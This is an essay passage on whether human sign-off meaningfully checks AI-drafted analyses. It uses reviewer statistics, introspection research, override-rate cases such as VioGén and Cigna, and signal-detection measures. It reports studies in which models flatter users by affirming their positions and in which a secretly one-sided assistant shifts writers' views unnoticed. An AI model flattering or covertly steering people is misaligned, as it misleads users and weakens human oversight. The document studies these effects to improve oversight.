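The ideal rule gives the same results. The odds that the analysis is right start at 9 to 1. An approval multiplies those odds by the reviewer's approval rate for sound work divided by her approval rate for faulty work. This ratio is 95/30, or about 3.2, for the reviewer who always judges, and 99/86, or about 1.15, for the one who usually defers. For one who always defers, it is exactly 1, as it is for the follower of Goldman's guru.

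This holds even if, like Gail, she has good reason to trust the model.

### Several signatures on one model's work

An organisation might ask for a second signature. If both reviewers always judge the analysis themselves, and make their mistakes independently, an analysis that both approve is correct about 98.9% of the time. If each defers to the model in 80% of cases, that falls to 92.3%, which is lower than after a single approval from a reviewer who always judges. It would take approvals from about eight reviewers who defer this often to match that single approval.

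Even these figures are too high if the reviewers share a source of error. The 98.9% figure is based on the assumption that when one reviewer approves a faulty analysis, the other still has only a 30% chance of approving it, so both approve just 9% of faulty analyses. But if the model's draft contains a persuasive argument for a bad comparison group, an argument that convinces one reviewer will probably convince the other. If they always reach the same verdict, both approve 30% of faulty analyses, and the figure stays at 96.6% despite the second signature. For reviewers who usually defer, the 92.3% would fall back towards 91.2%. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes the same point about AI systems that review code written by a similar AI, where two checkers with the same blind spots together miss nearly as much as one.

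In *Experts*, Goldman compared such agreement to a rumour, which becomes no more credible as more people repeat it if they all accepted it uncritically from the same source. David Coady replied in *When experts disagree* (2006) that this argument rests on a false general principle, that opinions which aren't independent add no weight. The principle could fail for sign-off if, for example, three departments had each tested several models before choosing the same one. Their choices would be some evidence that the model is good, even if nobody in those departments had read this report. But the director would need to hear about those tests only once, and signatures on later reports would add nothing to that evidence.

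Agreement among reviewers is also poor evidence that they are independent. Wanzel, Rollwage and colleagues (2021) note in *Do judges prefer advisors with dependent or independent errors?* that advisers whose errors depend on each other usually agree more but are less accurate. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) gives an example in which three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers submitted to an imaginary conference. Unless the reviewers err independently, the pattern of nominations fits equally well with every nominated paper being good and with none being good. To find out how many are good, someone has to judge the papers another way.

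The same caution applies when a person can see a model's judgments while deciding whether to approve them. For *HOLogicBench* (2026), a test of logical reasoning, a reviewer examined a model's notes on 64 answers and agreed with the model in 57 cases about whether the answer contained a definite error. According to the paper, this 89% measures neither the accuracy of the notes nor the agreement between independent people, because the reviewer could see the notes.

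### When deferring is the better policy

A reviewer who judges the analyses instead of deferring to the model can also reject good work. In the example of 1,000 analyses, she rejects 45 sound ones and 70 faulty ones. If she replaces all 115 with her own, she gets more right answers than she would by deferring, as long as at least 46 of her replacements (40%) are right.

If the model is more accurate, her replacements have to be right much more often for her judgment to help. Suppose the model is right 99% of the time and she still rejects 5% of sound analyses and 70% of faulty ones. Out of 10,000 analyses, she rejects 495 sound ones and 70 faulty ones. About 88% of her replacements must be right just to match the accuracy of signing everything. If she can't manage that, deferring is more accurate and saves her time, but her signature then gives no assurance beyond the model's 99% accuracy.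 If she had used her own judgment, the analyses she approved would have been right about 99.7% of the time, but the organisation would have made more mistakes overall because she would have replaced some sound analyses with wrong ones.

Saving time can be a reason to defer to a model, even for a reviewer who never rejects good work. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which could look up lines of company accounts to check a draft. The researchers told it how often drafts were wrong and how much time checks and mistakes would take up. In 96% of reviews, it looked up either everything or nothing, and it switched between the two at an error rate somewhere between 2% and 5%. At 5%, a full check took 27 minutes, while skipping it would lose an expected 30. If each mistake took up the same amount of time, skipping the check at 2% would lose only 12.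 The experiment didn't test people, but a person who wanted to save time would have the same reason to stop checking as the model improved, so her approvals would involve less checking even as the reports became more reliable.

An organisation that wants accurate reports can therefore reasonably tell its staff to defer to the model, but then it can't present their signatures as a check on the model.

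### Where the arithmetic stops

All of these calculations need ground truth. On a judgment call, there is no 90%, 95% or 30% to start from.

In 91% of runs without an assigned lean, Claude Code made the same choices. That figure measures consistency, and Claude Code could be just as consistent in favouring the other options. A good record on questions with known answers doesn't show that a model's advice is sound on questions without them either. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* found, however, that users carry their beliefs about an AI from one kind of task to another.

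Some facts, such as the new clinic in the neighbouring district, bear on judgment calls, and a reviewer can update on them in the ordinary way. But once she knows the facts, her approval can't make either way of weighting the cooperative's farms more likely to be correct.

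## Can reviewers tell where their reasons came from?

A director who asks his analyst whether she judged a report herself or deferred to the model may get a wrong answer. In the farm study, 52% of participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, although coin flips had settled most of the choices behind it. They probably weren't lying, since people can give a sincere and sensible account of their reasons that leaves out what actually influenced them.

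### Plausible reasons and real ones

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a survey in which 52 passersby chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them.

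Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly lead someone to make it, rather than by remembering how they made it. On this account, people cite a stocking's weave rather than its place on the table because the place doesn't sound like a reason to choose it.

An older experiment by Norman Maier comes closer to a reviewer's situation. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart to reach one while holding the other, and participants had to tie them together. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Some participants had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which helped nobody. These participants all said the twirling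 had helped and denied that the moving cord had played any part.

People can also forget that they changed their minds. George Goethals and Richard Reckman had high school students discuss busing, the policy of transporting children to other schools to racially integrate those schools. In each group, a student working for the researchers argued against whatever the others believed, and most of those who had supported busing came to oppose it. On average, they then recalled having opposed it from the start, even though they knew the researchers could check. An analyst who says that the model didn't change her mind may be misremembering in the same way.

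But people are sometimes right about their reasons. Nisbett and Bellows had women assess a job applicant from a file in which the researchers varied details such as her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women's accounts of what had affected their rating of her intelligence closely matched the actual effects (a correlation of 0.94), but their accounts of what made them like her did not (−0.31). People who never saw the file and only guessed how such details would affect them were about as accurate on both.

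Nisbett and Wilson therefore count an explanation as evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. The director learns little about how the analyst chose the comparison group for the nurse-visit review from her explanation if a colleague who knew only which group she chose could have written it.

These experiments don't show that people never know their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and they admit that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly. Critics also objected to the statistical tests in several of the studies.

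### Estate agents and the asking price

Expertise may not help people recognise what influenced their judgment. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a 1987 study in which Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents and students tour a house and appraise it, after giving different people different listing prices. The agents had an average of seven to nine years' experience, yet the listing price influenced their appraisals as strongly as it did the students'. The students admitted this influence, but the agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgment.

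A later experiment, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found an anchoring index of 67% for estate agents, meaning that the difference between two groups' average estimates was 67% of the difference between the prices they saw. If one group saw a price $30,000 higher, its average estimate would be about $20,000 higher.

A real listing price usually carries some information about a house, so the agents weren't necessarily wrong to move towards it. Their denial that it influenced them is harder to defend. They may not have noticed the influence, or they may have denied it because they knew a professional appraiser isn't supposed to rely on the asking price. Nisbett and Wilson's theory fits the first possibility, since training gives agents, unlike students, a list of things that ought to determine a house's value, which they can recite when asked.

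Training can also make explanations more accurate. Nisbett and Wilson found that stockbrokers and clinical psychologists could describe, at least roughly, how much weight they gave to different factors, probably because they had learned rules for weighing them. An experienced analyst may likewise describe the textbook part of her method accurately but miss an influence no textbook mentions, such as having read the model's draft first.

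### Defending a choice one didn't make

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues asked participants to pick the more attractive of two photographed faces, then used a card trick to hand them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most didn't notice the swap and gave reasons for preferring a face they had just rejected. The researchers call this choice blindness. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) connects it to Nisbett and Wilson's work on introspection.

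Those reasons can't have produced the choice, because the participant had chosen the other face. But a preference between two strangers' faces may be weak, and the choice had no consequences. An analyst would surely notice if someone replaced a comparison group she had spent a week building, but she might not notice a change to how patients were weighted if she had accepted the draft's version in a few seconds.

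### Writing with an opinionated assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest saw suggested text from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Whichever side the assistant took, people who saw its suggestions were about twice as likely to argue that side as people who wrote alone.

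The assistants also affected what people said they believed. In a survey after the task, 45% of people with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text, so they hadn't just let the assistant write for them. Even among people who spent four to six minutes on their posts, the posts differed clearly between groups.

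Only 10% of participants whose opinions the assistant's suggestions supported noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced. Among those whose opinions the suggestions opposed, 30% noticed, but more than half still called them balanced and reasonable. About 34% of the first group thought the assistant had affected their argument, compared with about 20% of the second. The first group had also accepted more suggestions, so they may have judged the assistant's influence by how much of its text they used. The grouping is rough because participants reported their earlier opinions only after the task.

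Many of those who denied any influence may have been right about their opinions. Changing the survey answers of only one person in ten could produce a rise from 35% to 45%, although the assistant had a larger effect on the posts. But nearly everyone did receive one-sided advice. Independent raters judged that 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported the assigned side. Most participants therefore did not notice that the advice on their screens was one-sided.

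Mor Naaman, who worked on that experiment, published a larger follow-up with colleagues in March 2026. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, more than 2,500 people took part in two experiments on topics such as the death penalty and whether felons should vote. Those who saw biased suggestions moved almost half a point towards the AI's position on a five-point scale, and roughly three-quarters of the people with AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* reports that views shifted even among people who used none of the suggested text. Telling people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't prevent the shift.

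An analyst can therefore truthfully say she rejected all of the model's wording and still have absorbed its view of the problem. Requarth points out that noticing a bad suggestion is a different skill from noticing that your sense of the problem has changed. The analyst might reject the model's way of handling missing discharge dates, devise a better one, and never think about the clinic in the neighbouring district because it wasn't in the model's output.

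### Remembering whose idea it was

*The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) tested a more modest ability, remembering which ideas came from a model. In the study, 184 people thought of short solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then wrote a sentence about each. They used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later, they saw the sentences again and said whether they had produced each idea and its wording alone or with AI.

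| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

The second row is the most worrying for sign-off. People were right only 37.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing, so forgetting alone doesn't explain the result. They probably inferred that the idea was theirs because they had written the sentence themselves. More than half of the participants said that writing style could help them work out the source. An analyst who takes the comparison group from a model's draft and describes it in her own words could easily make the same inference.

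Participants also credited the AI with their own ideas, about 36% of the time when they had thought of an idea and the chatbot had written it up. A reviewer may therefore credit the model with a good idea that was hers.

Participants each produced 40 ideas, most of them about three words long, and had no reason to remember them. An analyst who makes five important choices in two weeks will probably be better at remembering who suggested each one. But the farm study is only weak evidence for this, because its participants accurately recalled most of what they had decided, which is easier than recalling who had suggested it.

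### Confidence and performance

Zindulka and colleagues also asked participants how sure they were of each answer. Using AI lowered their confidence about where the ideas came from, but by much less than it lowered their accuracy. When the idea came from the AI and the participant wrote the sentence, accuracy was 55 percentage points lower than when both were the participant's own, while confidence fell only from 85 to 80 on a 100-point scale. In these cases, people were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Participants overestimated their overall accuracy by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

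People can also be wrongly confident in their work with AI. Requarth describes a 2025 study in which people used ChatGPT to answer questions from the Law School Admission Test. Those who knew more about AI were more confident in their performance but judged it less accurately. This doesn't show that knowledge of AI caused the overconfidence, since confident people may be more inclined to learn about AI.

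A 1997 experiment by B.J. Fogg and Clifford Nass is better evidence that a machine can raise people's opinion of their own work. Participants played a guessing game, and a computer praised some of them after each round. Although the researchers had repeatedly told the praised participants that the praise had nothing to do with how they played, these participants rated their own performance higher than those who received generic feedback.

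A reviewer who asks the model whether her checks were thorough may similarly become more confident in signing off without having made another check. Requarth cites a March 2026 study in which 11 AI models affirmed users' positions nearly 50% more often than people did. Users often called the flattering models objective or fair.

### The case for asking anyway

Ericsson and Simon (1980) argue in *Verbal Reports as Data* that researchers who distrust self-reports have often asked the wrong questions. People can usually report what they are attending to, because it is still in short-term memory. If they are asked later, they have to retrieve it from long-term memory and may fill the gaps by inference. An analyst's account of her reasoning is therefore more reliable if she thinks aloud while checking the hospital records than if she explains her decision a week later.

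Many of the participants in Nisbett and Wilson's review had to explain things they had never thought about. Researchers asked one group why they had accepted stronger electric shocks than average. The participants hadn't compared themselves with the average at the time, so they couldn't remember an answer and could only propose a theory. Questions about what people would have done under other conditions have the same problem. An analyst can't remember whether she would have signed the opposite conclusion, because nobody gave her a draft that argued for it.

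People report the steps they actually took much more accurately. In one card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, participants' reasons matched where they had put the card on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. In another, people's descriptions of how they had responded to earlier problems matched their answers in more than 90% of the sequences. These tasks had simple rules, so an analyst's account of two weeks' work would probably be less complete.

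People thinking aloud tend to leave out steps that have become automatic, and they say less when the task is hard. If the director also asks the analyst to justify each choice as she makes it, he may change how she thinks, because she has to attend to reasons she would otherwise have skipped. That may improve the review, but it makes her account poor evidence of how she works when nobody asks.

Even a perfect record of the analyst's thoughts wouldn't show where they came from. She might say aloud that both districts had the same winter, and mean it, a minute after reading it in the draft.

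But a reviewer can still base her judgment on an argument she didn't come up with. A student who repeats Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes may fully understand it, even if she would never have found it herself. Participants in the farm study who repeated the agent's arguments may likewise have understood and accepted them. By the basis test, a choice can be the reviewer's own if she now makes it for those reasons, whoever thought of them first.

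### What to ask a reviewer

Nisbett and Wilson agree with Ericsson and Simon that people know a good deal about what they attended to and what results they reached along the way. A director can therefore ask about particular steps, preferably on the same day.

| Question | What the answer can draw on | How informative it is |
|---|---|---|
| Did you decide this yourself? | A theory about what caused the choice | Hardly at all |
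| Would you have signed the opposite conclusion? | A prediction about a draft she never saw | Hardly at all |
| What did you think before you read the draft? | Memory of an opinion that may since have changed | Little, unless she wrote it down then |
| Which records did you open, and what did you find? | Memory of specific steps | Quite informative if she answers soon |
| Which other comparison groups did you consider? | Memory of specific alternatives | Quite informative if she can describe them |
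| What would make this comparison misleading? | Her understanding of the argument | Informative about understanding, but not about who had the idea |

Asking for details matters because "yes" is an easy answer. Ericsson and Simon make this point about people who say they solved a problem by breaking it into smaller goals. Someone could say this without remembering any of the goals, but would find it harder to name specific ones that fitted the rest of the evidence. Similarly, an analyst who says only that she considered alternatives has told the director little. If she says she tried the same district a year earlier and dropped it because the hospital had changed how it recorded discharges, she has probably done some of the work.

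Asking an analyst what would make the comparison misleading is similar to the defence test. If she answers that a new clinic in the neighbouring district would, she understands why the comparison works, even if she would have accepted a different comparison just as readily.

Analysts can also exaggerate, particularly if they know which answers the director hopes for. An analyst's admission that she considered no other comparison group is easier to believe, because it makes her look worse.

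## Can anyone else tell whether a reviewer judged independently?

If the analyst can't reliably say how she reached her conclusion, her director can look at what she did, though the easiest measures are the least informative. He might count how often she disagrees with the model, check how long she had the hospital records open, or compare her estimates from before and after she read the draft. He could also change what she sees, by putting a mistake into a draft or varying which option the draft supports.

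### How often she agrees

The agreement rate is the share of decisions in which the reviewer's final answer matches the model's, and the override rate is the share in which it doesn't. Suppose five of 100 drafts are wrong, and the analyst rejects five and approves the rest. Her agreement rate is 95% whether she rejected the five wrong drafts or picked five at random.

A person and a model can also agree often without either influencing the other. If each is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are independent, both will be right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%, so they will agree 68% of the time.

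ThinkTech's *Overreliance on AI*, a guide for organisations, treats an override rate that stays below 5% as a possible sign of rubber-stamping where some disagreement would be normal. It acknowledges that the AI may be accurate, and suggests comparing the rate with one from the first weeks of use, when reviewers were more vigilant. But a fall in the rate could also mean that the model has improved or that reviewers have learned which of its answers they can trust.

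The override record that critics cite most often in this debate, from Spain's VioGén system, has all these problems and some of its own. VioGén estimates the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner will suffer it again, and the police protect her according to the result. The EDPS credits the figure that officers agreed with the system 95% of the time to an audit. That audit, Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), had no access to the system's data and took the figure from a 2014 publication by Zurita Bayona. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* also dates it to a 2014 study, and adds that officers can raise the score by hand if they think the risk is higher. Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, repeats the 95% and credits it to Eticas, although the figure is more than a decade old and Spain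 reformed the system in 2025.

Eticas also describes the 95% figure in two ways, once as the share of scores that officers left unaltered and once as the share of officers who chose not to alter the score. The first could mean that every officer changes one score in twenty, so they all use their own judgment at least sometimes. The second could mean that one officer in twenty changes every score and the others never change any, in which case most officers may not be using their own judgment at all.

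The rate alone can't show that the officers are handing over their agency to the system, although Eticas concludes that they are. The system's worst failures can't show it either. Sanz Gallardo cites an analysis in which 55 of 247 women who were killed after a police assessment had received a rating of low or negligible risk. A careful officer with the same information might have made the same terrible mistakes.

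Eticas, citing another researcher, mentions that officers may question the score less when they have more work. Police workload doesn't change how much danger a woman is in, so if officers overrode the score less often in busy weeks and the cases were otherwise similar, something other than the evidence would be affecting their decisions. Outsiders would struggle to check this. According to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), the government had not released comprehensive data on how well VioGén works and had refused to open the algorithm to an outside audit.

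### How long she took and what she changed

A time log can show that a reviewer approved something faster than she could have read it. The standard example is the American health insurer Cigna, whose PxDx process compares the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and treatments the company accepts for it. If they don't match, one of the company's doctors can sign a denial. In March 2023, ProPublica reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months of 2022, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said that the doctors clicked and submitted, and that 50 claims took ten seconds.

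Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", and says in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), from a lawsuit over the denials, that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. A company spreadsheet that ProPublica saw allows a rough check without that figure. It credits one doctor with 121,000 denials in January and February 2022. Two months of eight-hour working days contain about 1.2 million seconds, so if the count is right, she had less than ten seconds per claim even if she did nothing else. That might be enough to compare two codes, but she couldn't have opened and read each patient's file.

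Cigna says she didn't need to. According to the company, its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and could work quickly because the policies already drew on the scientific literature. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". On this account, people did exercise medical judgment, but mostly when they wrote the policies. ProPublica describes one such occasion in 2014, when Cigna added a nerve test to the list. Officials expected the change to produce more than 17,800 new denials a year and save about $2.4 million.

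But deciding a whole category of claims is different from deciding one patient's claim. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received a letter with a Cigna doctor's signature saying that his $350 vitamin D blood test had not been medically necessary. The test had confirmed a deficiency. An outside reviewer later read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

Customers sued, partly because their insurance plans said that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected Cigna's reading of that promise, holding that the plain language of the plan does not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". It added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly can't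 even oversee the algorithm. The ruling came at an early stage, when a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the court has not decided whether the doctors actually worked this way. It also dismissed some of the plaintiffs' other claims, including the one for the unpaid benefits themselves. According to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) from August, the two sides were still questioning witnesses and proposed to keep arguing until March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action.

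A short review time can show that the reviewer didn't scrutinize the analysis, but a long one doesn't prove that she did. The analyst may have left the hospital records open while she was at lunch, or spent the whole afternoon on the summary because she liked the writing.

Edits are similarly weak evidence of independent judgment. The analyst in the nurse-visit example softened two sentences before she signed, which shows that she read those sentences but not that she checked any figures. If she had changed nothing, she might have skipped the draft, or she might have tested it thoroughly and found it sound. Replacing the comparison group would be better evidence, because she could hardly do that without noticing that the original group was a choice. But people can reject all of a model's wording and still absorb its view, as happened in the experiments with opinionated writing assistants.

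The director should perhaps look most closely at drafts whose conclusions the analyst expected. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people may examine an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion.

### What she thought before and after

The director learns more if the analyst writes down her own answer before she sees the model's. Researchers then often calculate the weight of advice, the share of the distance from her first estimate to the advice that her final estimate covers:

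weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose she first estimates that the visits prevented 40 readmissions, the model's estimate is 60, and she signs a report with a figure of 55. Her estimate has moved 15 of the 20 readmissions that separated it from the model's, so the weight of advice is 15/20, or 0.75. It would be 0 if she had stayed at 40 and 1 if she had adopted the model's figure.

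Unlike an agreement rate, this shows how far she moved after seeing the advice, but not whether she should have moved. A weight of 0.75 would be sensible if the model had used far better records than she had, and a mistake if it had double-counted patients. Anchoring, deference and updating on good evidence could all produce the same number. The formula also gives little information about yes-or-no decisions, where a person who initially disagrees with the advice can only score 0 or 1.

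For decisions with a correct answer, Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios that separate good changes from bad ones. The first looks only at cases in which the person was wrong and the AI was right:

relative AI reliance = changes to the right answer / all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right.

The second looks at the reverse:

relative self-reliance = right answers kept / all cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong.

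Suppose the analyst was wrong and the model right on 25 yes-or-no questions, and she changed her answer on 20 of them. Her relative AI reliance is 80%. On another 15 questions she was right and the model wrong, and she kept her answer on 6, so her relative self-reliance is 40%. Someone who always switches would score 100% and 0%, someone who never switches 0% and 100%, and someone who switches in a random 70% of disagreements about 70% and 30%. Each of these pairs adds up to 100%, but the analyst's adds up to 120%, so she is somewhat better than chance at knowing when to switch. She still gives up most of her correct answers when the model contradicts them.

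The director needs both ratios because one can rise while the other falls. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only listed features of the case, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. The uncertainty ranges were wide, but the pattern suggests that the examples made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong.

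In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) built a larger set of measures and applied it to four medical studies. They report 330 clinicians and about 15,000 decisions in total, though their participant counts for the individual studies add up to 314. In every study, the clinicians first gave their own answer, then saw an AI's, then gave a final one.

One of their measures, the influence index, compares how closely a person agrees with the AI before and after seeing its advice:

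influence index = agreement of the final answer with the AI − agreement of the first answer with the AI.

Both terms are corrected for chance, so that 0 stands for the agreement that guesswork would produce and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Study | Final answers that matched the AI | Answers changed to match the AI | Influence index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 81% | 7% | 0.13 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 79% | 10% | 0.18 |
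| Spine X-rays | 72% | 19% | 0.27 |
| Knee MRI scans | 71% | 3% | 0.00 |

The last two rows best show why agreement rates mislead. The doctors matched the AI almost equally often in both studies, but the AI had the most influence on the X-ray readings and none on the MRI readings. The 12 MRI radiologists were right 79% of the time before they saw the AI's advice, and the AI was right 80% of the time. If the radiologists' mistakes were independent of the AI's, they would have agreed with it about 67% of the time without seeing its advice, close to the 71% they reached after seeing it. The X-ray result is less precise because it comes from seven doctors and 12 images.

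Campagner and colleagues conclude that the MRI radiologists had a strong "self-anchoring bias". When a radiologist was wrong and the AI was right, the odds that she would stick to her answer were about seven times the odds that she would accept the correction. This ratio doesn't show that she was wrong to favour her own reading, because the radiologists and the AI were about equally accurate. If their mistakes were independent, the AI would have been right in only about half of their disagreements. A radiologist who ignored it would then have lost almost no accuracy on average, though she could have done better by working out when to accept its answer.

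Their measure of "appropriate influence" also needs careful interpretation. It compares how often people relied on the AI appropriately with how often they would have by chance, and it was below zero in three of the four studies, even though the clinicians became more accurate in all four. One reason may be that when the AI agrees with someone who was right from the start, the measure counts her reliance as appropriate only if she then becomes more confident, so a doctor who was already certain and correct counts against the AI.

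### Putting mistakes in the drafts

Before-and-after measures require the analyst to answer twice, which most sign-off doesn't involve. A director can test ordinary reviewing by planting known mistakes (seeded errors) in the material and seeing whether the analyst catches them. ThinkTech recommends such spot checks and notes that they work better when reviewers don't know which cases are tests, though this is harder to arrange.

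He also has to count how often she rejects sound work, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every seeded error. Suppose he gives her 100 analyses over a year, 20 with a seeded error and 80 that are sound. She rejects 6 of the faulty ones and 4 of the sound ones. Her hit rate is 6/20, or 30%, and her false-alarm rate is 4/80, or 5%.

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar operators, separates two things that affect these rates. One is how well she can tell faulty analyses from sound ones. The other is how ready she is to reject anything at all. The theory pictures each analysis as giving her some impression of wrongness, which is stronger on average for the faulty ones. She rejects an analysis when the impression passes her threshold. If the impressions follow a bell curve with the same spread for both kinds of analysis, then

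d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes about −1.64. The first measure, d′, is the distance between her average impressions of faulty and sound work, which is 0 if she can't tell them apart. The second, c, is her threshold for rejecting work. A higher c means she is more reluctant to reject it.

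| Reviewer | Faulty rejected, of 20 | Sound rejected, of 80 | Override rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst | 6 | 4 | 10% | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Rejects every tenth report | 2 | 8 | 10% | 0 | 1.28 |
| Stricter colleague | 12 | 15 | 27% | 1.14 | 0.32 |

The analyst and the reviewer who rejects every tenth report have the same override rate, but only the analyst responds to what is in the reports. Her stricter colleague catches twice as many errors because he rejects more reports of every kind, but he is hardly better at recognising errors. If the director told the analyst to be more suspicious, she could probably match her colleague's results, including his 15 false alarms. To do better, she would need more time, better access to the records or more skill.

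A change in how readily people follow AI advice can easily be mistaken for a change in how well they judge it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested whether explanations help people use AI advice. The explanations made people's reliance slightly more appropriate overall, by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points depending on the kind of advice. But they raised the tendency to follow the advice by about as much when it was wrong as when it was right. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. The paper warns against taking its result as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

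A hit rate also helps measure how much a signature should raise our confidence in an analysis. The analyst approves 95% of sound work and 70% of faulty work, so her approval multiplies the odds that an analysis is right by only about 1.4.

Twenty seeded errors are too few to give a precise estimate. A hit rate of 6 in 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 54%. The seeded errors also have to resemble the model's real mistakes. If the director plants only misplaced decimal points, the test won't show whether the analyst would notice badly chosen patients, which may be where the model fails. Finally, someone has to keep track of the seeded errors, or one could end up in a report that the authority acts on.

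A low hit rate doesn't prove deference either, since the analyst may have lacked the skill to find the problem. The director would also need to know how the analyst, or someone like her, does on the same questions without the model's answers, as in the experiments with wrong advice. If she gets them right alone but approves the model's wrong answers, the draft has kept her from catching errors she was able to catch.

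### Mistakes that nobody planted

Nobody could ethically plant errors in decisions about children at risk, but a software fault once introduced some by accident. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect should lead to an investigation. Since August 2016, they have used a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's risk of removal from home is 18 or above, the tool marks the case as a mandatory investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop it.

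The county later discovered that the tool had been calculating some scores from wrong data. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores workers saw with the ones they should have seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

Workers sent 66% of all the cases marked as mandatory for investigation, and 57% of those the tool had marked by mistake. They therefore overrode the tool in 34% of all marked cases and 43% of the mistaken ones, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval. Treating 43% as the hit rate and 34% as the false-alarm rate gives a d′ of about 0.24. The true value is somewhat higher because the 34% includes the mistaken cases, but the workers were clearly far from perfect at spotting inflated scores.

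The workers did much better when the score was too low. Among cases that showed a score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. Of the cases they investigated, more than half of the underestimated ones led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. So the workers were picking out families that investigators also thought needed help, not just disagreeing with the tool more often.

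An agreement rate would not have shown this, and neither would the change in behaviour when the tool arrived. Before then, workers investigated 58% of the cases that the tool would correctly have marked as mandatory. Afterwards they investigated 71%, which looks like growing deference. The score evidently influenced them, but they also kept responding to other evidence.

The fault also explains why they could. Part of it replaced some information about families with zeros, including histories that the workers could still look up in the county's records. The workers had also heard the call and had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that all of this helped, and they ask whether people who start work with the tool already in place would do as well. A reviewer who sees only the model's summary of the hospital records has no other source to check it against.

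This record has an advantage over most seeded-error tests because nobody knew it was a test. But the errors weren't random, so cases with wrong scores may have differed from the rest in other ways that affected how workers treated them. A "wrong" score here means one the tool would not have given with the right data, so it may still have been right about the child.

### Testing judgment calls

Seeded errors can't show who made a judgment call, because neither option is an error. The director can instead use the farm study's method and randomly vary which option the model argues for. Before each nurse-visit report, the director could flip a coin to decide whether the model argues for using the neighbouring district or the same district a year earlier as the comparison.

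Suppose the analyst makes 40 such calls in a year and picks the model's option in 30 of them. Matching the lean 75% of the time corresponds to a flip rate of 50 percentage points:

flip rate = 2 × share of choices that match the lean − 1.

With only 40 calls, the true flip rate could be anywhere from about 18 to 75 points. A single analyst might need several years to make enough calls for a precise estimate, so an organisation would learn more quickly by pooling a whole team's calls. But the team's average could hide one member who always defers and another who never does.

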